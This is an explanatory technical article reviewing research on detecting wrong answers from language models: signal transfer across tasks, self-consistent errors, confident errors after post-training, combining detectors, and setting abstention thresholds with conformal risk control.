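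With Llama, this scored 0.66 on the training dataset, slightly better than either signal alone. When the training data came from a single dataset or from a different task, it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability. The method mainly prevents the damage caused by a classifier that transfers badly. It also currently needs the ranks of a whole batch of answers, so a system that handles one question at a time would have to compare each answer with a stored set instead.

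### Long answers

The fallback fails on long answers, where sequence probability is no better than chance. In the tests by Stacey and colleagues, its average ratio over PubMedQA and the two sets of news summaries was −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma. The middle-layer classifier scored 0.32 with both models on the dataset it was trained on, but no more than 0.12 in any transfer setting.

The grading may be part of the problem. When a judge model graded the long answers instead of AlignScore, the same Llama classifier still scored 0.14 in three of the four transfer settings and 0.08 in the last. In a small check, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of news summaries from the XSum dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, AlignScore's agreement with the researcher's preferences was 0.32 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.56), and the judge model's was 0.52. A classifier trained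 on the judge's labels also scored −0.08 on its own long-answer dataset when AlignScore did the grading, so the two graders evidently measure different things.

Srey and colleagues got much better results from untrained signals by scoring one claim at a time. For Qwen3 8B, the average AUROC over the eight other sets of subjects was 0.668 for the highest token probability, 0.682 for token entropy and 0.684 for marginal energy. All three beat the classifiers trained on 256 claims from the first set of biographies, whose averages ranged from 0.620 to 0.641 depending on their input.

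The two findings are compatible. A long summary can contain one false sentence among ten true ones, and a single score for the whole text averages over all of them. Sequence probability also falls as a text gets longer, whereas Srey and colleagues average over tokens. So splitting a long answer into claims before scoring it looks more promising than searching for a better score for the whole answer.

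Untrained signals still vary widely by subject. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.763 on claims about films but 0.571 on claims about events. Marginal energy ranged from 0.542 on the first set of biographies to 0.768 on films. Its direction was the same on all nine sets, though it had varied across the nine datasets of Minut and colleagues. This may be because all nine sets here ask for the same kind of text.

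Srey and colleagues also trained classifiers on all seven short-answer benchmarks together and applied them to the claims without further training. On Qwen3 8B, the classifiers that used compact features were among the best methods. On Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, untrained signals often did as well or better, and in some subjects the classifiers were close to chance. These classifiers are a reasonable starting point when a new task has no labels yet, but they would need testing on each new subject.

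The recipe can even work for a model whose hidden states are not available. Srey and colleagues fed the generated claims to a second, open model and ran the classifier on that model's internal features. This sometimes worked as well as using the original model's features, but the results depended on the choice of second model and features.

### Sampling scores on new tasks

There is less evidence on how inconsistency scores transfer to new tasks, because these studies concentrate on classifiers. A model that gives many different answers to a factual question must be wrong in most of them, so no training set is needed to establish that disagreement indicates error. But the method of judging agreement can fail on a new task. Ou and colleagues found that a score based on entailment was no better than chance on programming problems.

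Srey and colleagues included semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers, in their tests on claims. The table compares it with token entropy, which needs only one answer, on four of the nine sets for Qwen3 8B.

| Claims about | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| People, first set | 0.719 | 0.669 |
| People, second set | 0.618 | 0.687 |
| Artworks | 0.649 | 0.686 |
| Books | 0.674 | 0.617 |

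The AUROC of semantic entropy varies by 10 points even between two sets of biographies, and each signal scores higher twice. Sampling doesn't require training on the right task, but it doesn't guarantee a steady AUROC either. A user who can run only one test on the new task should include a single-answer baseline in it.

### Why thresholds travel badly

A threshold can fail even if the direction and the ranking carry over to a new task, because the share of wrong answers changes. In the tests on claims by Qwen3 8B, the judge model labelled 67% of the claims in the first set of biographies as wrong, compared with 11% of the claims about books. Some of this gap comes from the labelling, since the judge received reference texts only for that first set.

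Suppose a classifier gives accurate probabilities of error on the biographies and separates right from wrong equally well on the books. Of the book claims it scores at 0.50, only about 6% would be wrong. If a system rejected every claim scored above 0.50, most of the rejected claims would be correct. When only the error rate has changed, subtracting 2.8 from the classifier's constant corrects all its probabilities. A modest random sample of labelled answers is enough to estimate the new error rate.

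A new task usually changes more than the error rate, and the classifiers' probabilities are inaccurate even on the training dataset. Averaged over five models, Srey and colleagues found an expected calibration error there of 0.154 for classifiers using internal variance and 0.227 for those using the averaged hidden state. On other datasets, the inputs with the best AUROC were not necessarily the best calibrated, so a classifier chosen for its ranking may still give inaccurate probabilities.

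Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, try to put the scores for every task on one scale. Their Calibrated Entropy Score takes the average and the highest token entropy in a single answer and converts them using a reference distribution, so a raw entropy of 0.4 might become "higher than 95% of the reference values". They tested the score on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models. They report that it matched methods that need several samples, and claim that it is directly comparable across models and tasks.

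A common scale would solve only part of the problem, because the error rate among accepted answers also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the reference values come from correct answers, and a cut-off at the 95th percentile rejects 5% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones on every task. If 10% of the model's answers are wrong, 4% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If 60% of its answers are wrong, 39% of the accepted ones will be. Controlling this error rate requires labelled answers from the new task, or an assumption about how that task differs from the old one.

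## Errors the model repeats, and combining signals to catch them

Even on a familiar task with a well-chosen threshold, an inconsistency score accepts wrong answers that the model repeats every time.

### Why more samples do not help

Sampling estimates how a model divides its probability among possible answers. More samples make the estimate more precise, but a model can give a wrong answer the same probability as a right one. Suppose a model wrongly names Milan as the capital of Italy with a probability of 99.9% on each draw. Ten samples all agree about 99% of the time, and a hundred about 90%. A thousand samples will probably include at least one different answer, but the same would be true if the model gave the right answer with that probability.

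Extra samples do help catch slightly less stable errors. If the model gives a wrong answer with 90% probability, ten samples all agree on it 35% of the time, but 40 samples do so only 1.5% of the time. Whether an error looks self-consistent therefore depends partly on the number of samples.

### How often models repeat their errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a model's greedy answer and sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entail one another, and an inconsistent error otherwise, even if only one sample differs.

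A lower temperature makes samples more likely to agree. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and the chance that 15 samples all give the first answer rises from 3.5% to 40%.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on questions from SciQ and TriviaQA, using five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

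Sampling therefore misses a larger share of a large model's errors. If a small model makes 900 inconsistent errors and 300 self-consistent ones, sampling misses a quarter of them. If a larger model makes 300 of each, sampling misses half. The fixed temperature may explain part of this pattern, because a model with more concentrated probabilities will repeat more of its answers, right or wrong.

In one example, a model kept naming aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, when the answer is magnesium. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on blogs, which suggests that the model learned it from its training data. In another example, a model repeatedly confused a full moon with a new moon. Tan and colleagues did not have the training data, so they could not confirm the cause of either error.

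### How four kinds of detector perform

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset, one with self-consistent errors and the other with inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over SciQ and TriviaQA and over four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model.

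| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Token probability | 0.563 | 0.754 |
| P(True) | 0.664 | 0.788 |
| Classifier trained on the other dataset | 0.749 | 0.886 |
| Classifier trained on the same dataset | 0.807 | 0.909 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues built the test sets. Every self-consistent error had an entropy of zero when they selected it, and no correct answer can score lower. At best, the correct answers all have zero entropy too, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The selection also raises the AUROC on inconsistent errors, because it removes the errors that semantic entropy cannot detect.

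Token probability is only slightly better than chance on self-consistent errors, probably because an answer that appears in every sample usually has a high probability. The classifiers lose 10 to 14 points but remain useful, so the hidden states contain some evidence of error even when the answers don't vary.

Classifiers might perform worse in deployment than in these tests. Tan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of error, so the one tested on self-consistent errors was trained on no other kind of error. An ordinary training set contains both kinds, and a classifier trained on it could learn mainly to recognise the uncertainty that accompanies inconsistent errors.

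### Adding a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. Qwen2.5 7B made 952 self-consistent errors on SciQ, and Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to 28.7% of those questions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the overlap was 15.9%. On TriviaQA, the overlaps were 13.6% and 5.4%, respectively. On the remaining questions, the second model could have been right, made a different error, or given varied answers.

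Tan and colleagues use this difference in a cross-model classifier. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, which reads the text without writing anything. One classifier reads the first model's hidden states and produces an error score $s_M$. Another reads the second model's hidden states and produces $s_V$. The final score is a weighted average:

$$s=(1-\lambda)s_M+\lambda s_V$$

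They choose $\lambda$ on separate labelled answers. This raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864, averaged over the same four models and two datasets. When the classifiers were trained on the other dataset, it rose from 0.749 to 0.828. AUROC on inconsistent errors also improved by about three points in each case.

An earlier version of the paper by Tan and colleagues reports the second model's score separately, which shows how much the combination adds. The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, where the classifier using Qwen's own hidden states scored 0.825.

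| Second model | Second model's score alone | Combined score | Weight on second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The two small models score lower than Qwen2.5 7B's own classifier, but adding either one improves the result, so they contribute information that Qwen2.5 7B lacks. With the large models, almost all of the gain comes from replacing Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states with those of a stronger model. The best weight for Qwen2.5 72B is 1, which means Qwen2.5 7B contributes nothing to that combination.

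Anyone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model could have it answer the question instead of the smaller model. The cross-model classifier takes only one pass over an existing answer, so it uses less compute than generating a long response, but it saves less when the answer is a few words long.

### Post-training and confident errors

Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, a preprint from September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues argue that this post-training greatly increases the number of confident errors. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

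| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Error rate among confident answers, base | Error rate among confident answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, but the tuned models also gave many more confident right answers. The error rate among confident answers, calculated here from the published counts, still rose by a factor of three to ten. A 0.95 threshold that works on a base model is therefore much less safe on its tuned version.

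The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's results conflict. In a separate breakdown, Qwen3 8B makes 92 confident errors before tuning and 924 after it, a tenfold increase rather than the 35-fold one in the main results. Confident errors increase in both, but accuracy falls after tuning in the main results and rises in the breakdown.

Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that most of the increase in confident errors comes from changes in the model's weights rather than from the chat format. For Llama 3 8B, confident errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 in the tuned model with the chat format, but only to 108 without it. The increase without the format is 15% of the increase with it for Llama, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 51% for Mistral 7B. These shares are approximate because the base models' prompts included two worked examples that the tuned models' prompts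 did not.

A sequence of public checkpoints based on Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence that training itself matters, because answers stay about the same length throughout. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example responses, 621 after preference training, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The error rate among confident answers rose from 4% to 13%.

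Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to favour one response over another. Its loss rewards widening the gap between the two, however wide it already is. Huang and colleagues capped the gap, setting a lower cap when the original model was less certain. After ten passes over the training data, Mistral 7B made 1,480 confident errors with the cap and 2,137 without it. After one pass, the counts were 1,591 and 1,630, so the cap mattered mainly under unusually long training.

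### What still separates confident answers

Huang and colleagues then sampled ten new answers for each of 1,000 confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the errors persisted in Mistral 7B and 72.3% in Qwen3 8B. The paper is unclear about whether an error had to appear in all ten samples to count as persistent.

Raising the temperature made the models repeat fewer of their errors, but it made sampling only slightly more useful for catching them. At temperature 1, only 44% of Mistral's errors and 50% of Qwen's persisted. The AUROC of self-consistency rose only from 0.535 to 0.548 for Mistral and from 0.516 to 0.525 for Qwen, evidently because the extra variation affected right answers too.

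They compared several signals on 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all with a probability of at least 0.95:

| Signal | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Answer probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Final-layer entropy (token entropy computed from the last layer's output) performs best, but it scores only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the answer's own probability. The difference between a probability of 0.96 and one of 0.999 is still informative. Neither signal requires drawing more samples.

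One of the paper's self-consistency figures must be wrong. It reports a low AUROC for this signal, but also says the signal can catch 95% of Qwen's errors without flagging any right answers, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.95. The low AUROC fits better with how often the model repeats its errors.

Classifiers trained on labelled answers did better than any of these signals. Classifiers using layer 31 of Mistral 7B's 32 layers scored between 0.80 and 0.82 across three versions of the model when tested on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident errors. These scores are close to the average Tan and colleagues found for self-consistent errors.

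### Confident errors from misleading sources

A false passage in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to write misleading versions of the supporting passages for 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. They then sampled 15 answers to each question with no passage, with the correct passage and with the misleading one, using Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B, a model designed mainly for Arabic.

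Some questions were ones that a model answered mostly correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with a misleading one. On these questions, the uncertainty values for the most confident tokens became more concentrated and generally lower when the misleading passage was added, even though its conflict with the model's own knowledge might have been expected to raise uncertainty. The change was largest for Gemma and modest for Fanar.

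The prompt partly explains this, because it instructed the models to answer only from the supplied sources. A model could therefore be justifiably certain about what the passage claimed, even though the claim was false. The uncertainty score also used raw logits, which can shift between prompts without changing the probabilities. The risk is still real, because many retrieval systems use similar instructions.

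Classifiers outperformed most of the direct uncertainty scores in the same paper. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the best classifier scored 0.812, compared with 0.774 for average log-probability. However, Zhou, Medina and Chawla designed this comparison for answers that rely on the model's own knowledge, so it doesn't show that classifiers can detect errors caused by false passages.

Sampling again with the same passage will usually repeat the error. A program could instead generate one answer with the passage and one without it, then compare them. Disagreement would show that the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge, but not which of the two is wrong. A correct passage that fills a gap in the model's knowledge also makes the answers differ.

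### Majority votes in a clinical test

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated sampling reduces harmful mistakes. Eight models answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, once with greedy decoding and again by majority vote, usually over 20 samples. A radiologist marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay.

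Without supporting documents, voting raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered the rate of high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. With retrieved documents, voting raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.2% and lowered high-risk errors from 7.4% to 6.9%. Voting can correct an error only if the right answer appears more often among the samples than the wrong one, which was evidently not the case for most of these errors.

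Agreement among samples was also high for dangerous answers. When the study's 34 models had no documents, their average confidence, measured by answer stability, was 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a reliable safety signal. The averages alone don't show how well confidence ranks answers, because two groups with similar averages can still differ in how often their scores are low.

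They also combined three different models by majority vote. One group was Llama 3.3 70B, a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters and DeepSeek-R1. Without documents, the vote was wrong on 29 questions, and all three models chose the same wrong option on 14 of them. When all three received the same retrieved documents, the vote was wrong on 26 questions, but all three chose the same wrong option on 18 of them.

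With only 200 questions, this increase could be due to chance. A misleading document that affected all three models at once would also be expected to cause such an increase. Models are more likely to make the same error on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong options, so the low overlap that Tan and colleagues found on open-ended questions may not apply here.

### What each signal can separate

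Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a program samples ten answers to each. This table sorts invented results by whether the samples agree and whether the answer is right.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Samples all agree | 600 | 100 |
| Samples vary | 100 | 200 |

An inconsistency score separates the consistent answers in the first row from the varied answers in the second. Rejecting every varied answer removes 200 errors and leaves 700 answers, of which 100, or 14.3%, are wrong. A stricter threshold can't reduce this error rate because all 700 answers have the same score. The score may still help among the varied answers, since wrong answers may vary more than right ones.

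Answer probability and token entropy can separate some right answers from wrong ones in the first row, because a model can repeat two answers equally often but assign them slightly different probabilities. A classifier trained on error labels can usually separate more of them. A second model helps catch errors that it doesn't also make.

If a classifier flags 60% of the wrong answers in the first row and 10% of the right ones, rejecting the flagged answers leaves 540 right and 40 wrong. The error rate falls from 14.3% to 6.9%, and the program answers 58% of all questions instead of 70%. If the classifier instead flagged 10% of each group at random, 540 right and 90 wrong answers would remain, so the program would reject 70 answers without lowering the error rate.

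A second signal can have a high AUROC overall and still add nothing to the first. For example, another inconsistency score would also separate the two rows, but it would give every answer in the first row the same value. The relevant test is therefore the second signal's AUROC among answers whose samples agree.

### Combining confidence with consistency

CoCoA (2025) combines a model's confidence in an answer with the agreement among its samples. It multiplies an uncertainty value $u(y)$, such as minus the log-probability of the answer $y$, by the average dissimilarity between $y$ and $m$ sampled answers:

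$$U(y)=u(y)\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(y,\tilde y_j)\big)$$

For example, an answer with a probability of 0.6 has $u = 0.51$. If its average dissimilarity to the samples is 0.4, the combined score is 0.20. The score is high only if the model assigns the answer a low probability and the samples differ from it.

This design doesn't suit self-consistent errors. If every sample matches the answer exactly, the second factor is zero, so the product is zero whatever the answer's probability. Multiplication therefore removes the difference in probability, the only difference that could have separated answers in the first row. A weighted sum would keep it. In the GSM8K test by Hobelsberger and colleagues, CoCoA's combination of the two signals also had a lower AUROC than the answer's probability alone, although it was better calibrated.

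### Combining entropy with a classifier

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combine an entropy-based score with a classifier that predicts from the prompt's hidden states whether the model will answer correctly. A small logistic regression learns how to weight the two. They tested three entropy-based scores: semantic entropy, a classifier that predicts semantic entropy, and the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens.

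On TriviaQA, the better signal depended on the model:

| Model | Correlation between the signals | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.888 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.34 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.813 | 0.884 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.823 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy close to zero. The classifier gave these answers a wide range of scores, often with higher risk for the wrong ones. Cases like the first row of the invented table require this kind of separation.

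Averaged over the four models, the combined score generally improved AUROC and selective prediction on TriviaQA and two sets of medical questions. The main exception was on MedicalQA, the hardest set, where adding the classifier to semantic entropy did not reliably bring the actual error rate closer to the target. On biomedical questions, the combined scores could get Ministral's error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly everything, which was not possible with the entropy-based scores.

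Phillips and colleagues trained the logistic regression on the same answers as the classifier. A classifier's scores look more accurate on its own training answers than on new ones, so the regression may give those scores too much weight. They acknowledge this bias and used strong regularisation to limit it. Training the regression on separate labelled answers would avoid it.

### When a combination adds only noise or cost

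A moderate correlation between two signals doesn't mean that combining them will help, since a random number also has a low correlation with semantic entropy. Suppose each signal has an AUROC of 0.80 and normally distributed scores, with the same variance for right and wrong answers. Adding the two gives an AUROC of 0.88 if they are independent within each group of answers, 0.83 if their correlation within each group is 0.5, and 0.81 if it is 0.9. If the second signal is instead pure noise with the same variance, adding it with equal weight lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72.

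A regression can give a useless signal a weight near zero, but only if it has enough labelled answers. Those answers may include few self-consistent errors. If such errors make up 2% of all answers, a set of 500 contains about ten, which is too few to determine how much weight to give the second signal when they occur.

The amount of computation also depends on which signals are combined. Combining the classifier with semantic entropy requires several sampled answers, although Phillips and colleagues describe their gains as needing only a single pass through the model. Combining it with the answer's log-probability doesn't require the extra samples. For a model like Qwen3 4B, where the classifier already outperforms semantic entropy, semantic entropy should be added only if the combination beats the classifier alone by enough to justify the extra samples.

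## Deciding when the model should abstain

Whether a system uses one signal or several, someone has to choose the score above which it withholds an answer. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the option to abstain to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Chow's 1970 rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections by rejecting a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a fixed level. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought abstention to deep neural networks. Their algorithm uses labelled examples to set a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted predictions below a chosen limit.

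Deciding when a language model should abstain takes five steps: assigning penalties to wrong answers and abstentions, collecting labelled answers from the intended use, setting the threshold for abstaining, checking it on fresh data, and monitoring it after release.

### What errors and abstentions cost

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs $c_w$ and an abstention costs $c_a$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being wrong, giving it costs $p\,c_w$ on average, so the system should answer when

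$$p < \frac{c_a}{c_w}$$

If an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, the system should answer when the probability of error is below 10%. This rule needs accurate probabilities. If a signal only ranks answers, one can instead add up the penalties that each threshold produces on a set of labelled answers. The invented results below are for 500 questions, with a penalty of 1 for each abstention.

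| Rule | Answered | Wrong | Cost if an error costs 5 | Cost if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 150 | 4 | 370 | 430 |
| Looser threshold | 300 | 24 | 320 | 680 |
| Always answer | 500 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The looser threshold gives the lowest total penalty under the first penalty setting, and the strict threshold does under the second. Loosening the threshold adds 150 answers, 20 of them wrong, so it reduces the total penalty only if the penalty for an error is less than 7.5 times the penalty for an abstention. Of the added answers, 13% are wrong, compared with 8% of all answers given at the looser threshold.

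The downside of abstaining depends on what happens next. A specialist may have to spend a few minutes on the question, the system may have to run a search, or the user may leave without an answer.

### Labelled answers from the intended use

The labelled questions used to set the threshold should be a random sample of what users will ask, and the answers should come from the same model with the same prompt and settings. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect of using other data. They aimed for at most 10% errors among the answers given, and used the probability of the chosen option as the signal. With a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.8% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It answered 70.4%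 with a threshold set on 500 labelled ARC questions, and 55.9% with one set on only 100. Adding the MMLU-Pro labels to the 500 ARC labels lowered the share to 41.7%.

The labels also depend on the grader. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) points out that exact matching marks many valid answers as wrong, which makes the threshold far too strict. Its method instead counts an answer as right if it entails the reference answer. Because human labels are expensive, one version of the method also uses questions without them and limits the error rate of the automatic labels that replace them. However, a limit on errors defined by entailment doesn't cover false details that the model adds. "The capital of Italy is Rome, which lies on the Danube" would count as right because it entails the correct answer.

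Random grading mistakes usually make a system more cautious. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the share of ARC questions that Qwen3 4B answered fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%. If 7% of the answers are wrong, flipping 10% of the labels raises the apparent error rate to 15.6%, because most of the flips mark right answers as wrong. A lenient grader instead accepts wrong answers, which makes the threshold too loose, and nothing in the labelled data reveals the problem.

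### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced *conformal risk control* in 2022. It sets a threshold that keeps the average loss below a limit, without assuming anything about how the model or the signal works. The method requires a loss that never falls as the threshold loosens. For abstention, a suitable loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention.

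With $n$ labelled questions, let $k$ be the number that the system would answer wrongly at a given threshold. For a limit $\alpha$, the rule picks the loosest threshold with

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Suppose there are 500 labelled questions and the limit is 5%. At $k=24$ the left side is 25/501, or 4.99%, and at $k=25$ it is 5.19%. The rule therefore allows at most 24 wrong answers.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next question as an error, because its label is unknown. If we knew the labels of all 501 questions, we could pick the loosest threshold with at most 25 wrong answers among them. If the new question is like the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 501, so the probability that it is one of those wrong answers is at most 25/501. The real rule allows at most 24 wrong answers among the 500 labelled questions. Even if the new question is also an error, the total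 is at most 25, so the real threshold is never looser than the one chosen with all the labels, and the same bound applies.

Suppose the system answers 300 of the 500 questions at this threshold and gets 24 of them wrong. Its selective risk in the sample is 24/300, or 8%, well above 5%. But the rule's 5% limit applies to the share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly, which is 24/500, or 4.8%. This share equals the selective risk times the coverage (8% × 60%).

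The guarantee covers only the error rate over all questions. A system that answered 24 of the 500 questions and got all 24 wrong would also satisfy the rule. This rate is suitable when the total number of errors that reach users matters, for example because each one leads to a complaint. It misleads users who take it as the chance that the answer in front of them is wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of labelled questions. If the signal has no ties, nearly half of all sets of 500 would give a threshold whose true rate is above 5%, and about 15% of them would give one above 6%, although the average is just below 5%. The argument also fails if the new questions differ from the labelled ones, because the new question is no longer equally likely to be any of the 501.

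### Limiting errors among the answers given

Lee and colleagues aim for a different guarantee, the kind that Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm gives. They limit the error rate among the answers the system gives, and the limit holds with a set probability, such as 95%, over the choice of labelled questions. At 95%, an unlucky labelled set can still produce a threshold that lets the error rate exceed the limit, but this happens at most 5% of the time.

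These methods depend on an upper limit for the error rate, often the Clopper–Pearson limit. This is the highest true error rate at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of containing so few errors. For 24 errors in 300 answers, the limit is 11.1%. Showing that the error rate is below 5% would require at most eight errors in 300 answers.

Even with no errors, it takes 29 answers to show at 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. This is why Salem and colleagues' system answered no questions when they set its threshold on only 25 labelled ARC questions. Conformal risk control needs just 19 labelled questions for a 5% limit, because its guarantee is weaker.

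Salem and colleagues call their method conformal risk control, but it uses the Clopper–Pearson limit on the answers given, so their results don't test the $(k+1)/(n+1)$ rule.

### How a useful ranking can fail

In tests by Salem and colleagues, the choice of signal greatly affected how many questions the system could answer. Qwen3 4B gets about 87% of ARC-Challenge right, so meeting a 10% limit on errors requires only a modest improvement. Under that limit, the system answered 84.9% of the questions using the probability of the chosen option, 85.0% using token entropy, and 5.0% using a linear classifier trained to predict correctness.

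A signal can have a fairly good AUROC and still produce a result like this. Suppose a model answers 600 questions and gets 75 wrong. The table shows how two invented signals, F and G, each split the answers into a more certain group and a less certain group. Errors are spread evenly within each group.

| | Signal F | Signal G |
|---|---|---|
| More certain group | 500 answers, 40 wrong | 236 answers, 7 wrong |
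| Less certain group | 100 answers, 35 wrong | 364 answers, 68 wrong |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Upper limit on the error rate in the more certain group | 10.3% | 5.5% |

Signal F is good at finding a small group of very doubtful answers, but 8% of the answers it rates as more certain are wrong. A stricter threshold doesn't lower that rate, and it leaves fewer answers, which raises the upper bound on the error rate. A looser threshold adds answers from the group where 35% are wrong. No threshold keeps the upper bound within the 10% limit, so the system answers nothing. Signal G has the same AUROC but few confident errors, so the system can answer at least 236 of the 600 questions.

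Salem and colleagues attribute the classifier's failure to poor calibration. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because their method chooses among 100 quantiles of the signal's values. As Rabanser and Papernot explain, rescaling a score without changing the order of the answers doesn't change which answers are accepted at any level of coverage. Poor calibration could matter if it gave many answers exactly the same score. Otherwise the problem must be the ranking, most likely because confident errors are mixed in with the right answers.

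The published averages fit this explanation. Over 500 random splits of the data, the classifier's error rate averaged 1.3%, but it exceeded 10% in a tenth of the splits. Those splits account for at least 1.0 of the 1.3 points, so the system must have made almost no errors in most of the others, probably because it answered almost nothing. The procedure apparently found no acceptable threshold in most splits and occasionally found one by luck. Salem and colleagues give no AUROC or training details for the classifier, so it may also have been poor. The result is a reason to test a classifier at the intended error limit, but it is only weak evidence against error classifiers in general.

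Rabanser and Papernot tested ways of improving the ranking, mostly on image classifiers. They measured how far a model's accuracy at each level of coverage falls below that of a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap. Combining five separately trained networks narrowed it most. Noisy labels, limited models and shifts in the data each widened the gap, and a better threshold can't correct for any of them.

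### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A limit on the overall error rate may not hold within each group of questions. Suppose half of a system's answers are to easy questions, with 2% errors, and half are to hard ones, with 14% errors. The overall rate is 8%. If hard questions come to make up 80% of the answers, the overall rate rises to 11.6%, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed.

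Salem and colleagues tested such a change on ARC-Challenge. They set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied them to a mix in which half were hard. The table shows how often the error rate among the answers went above 10%.

| Model | One threshold for all questions | One threshold per difficulty group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
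| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

The researchers had defined difficulty by the same probability that served as the signal, which could have exaggerated the effect. With difficulty defined by another model's score, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of the splits, while separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

Using a separate threshold for each group raises the chance that at least one group exceeds its limit. If each of five groups has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%. Salem and colleagues therefore divide the 5% by the number of groups (the Bonferroni correction). With five groups, each threshold has to meet its limit with 99% confidence, which takes at least 44 labelled answers per group, even if none of them is wrong.

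Their full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels at the bottom. The system first tries the threshold for the question's most specific group. If the answer fails that threshold, or the group has no valid one, the system tries the next group up, whose threshold comes from the questions that the lower groups left unanswered. On the ordinary mix of ARC questions, the error rate over all answers never exceeded 10% for Qwen or Llama in 500 splits. But Qwen answered only 47.8% of the questions, compared with 84.9% under a single threshold, and Llama answered 47.5% instead of 69.5%.

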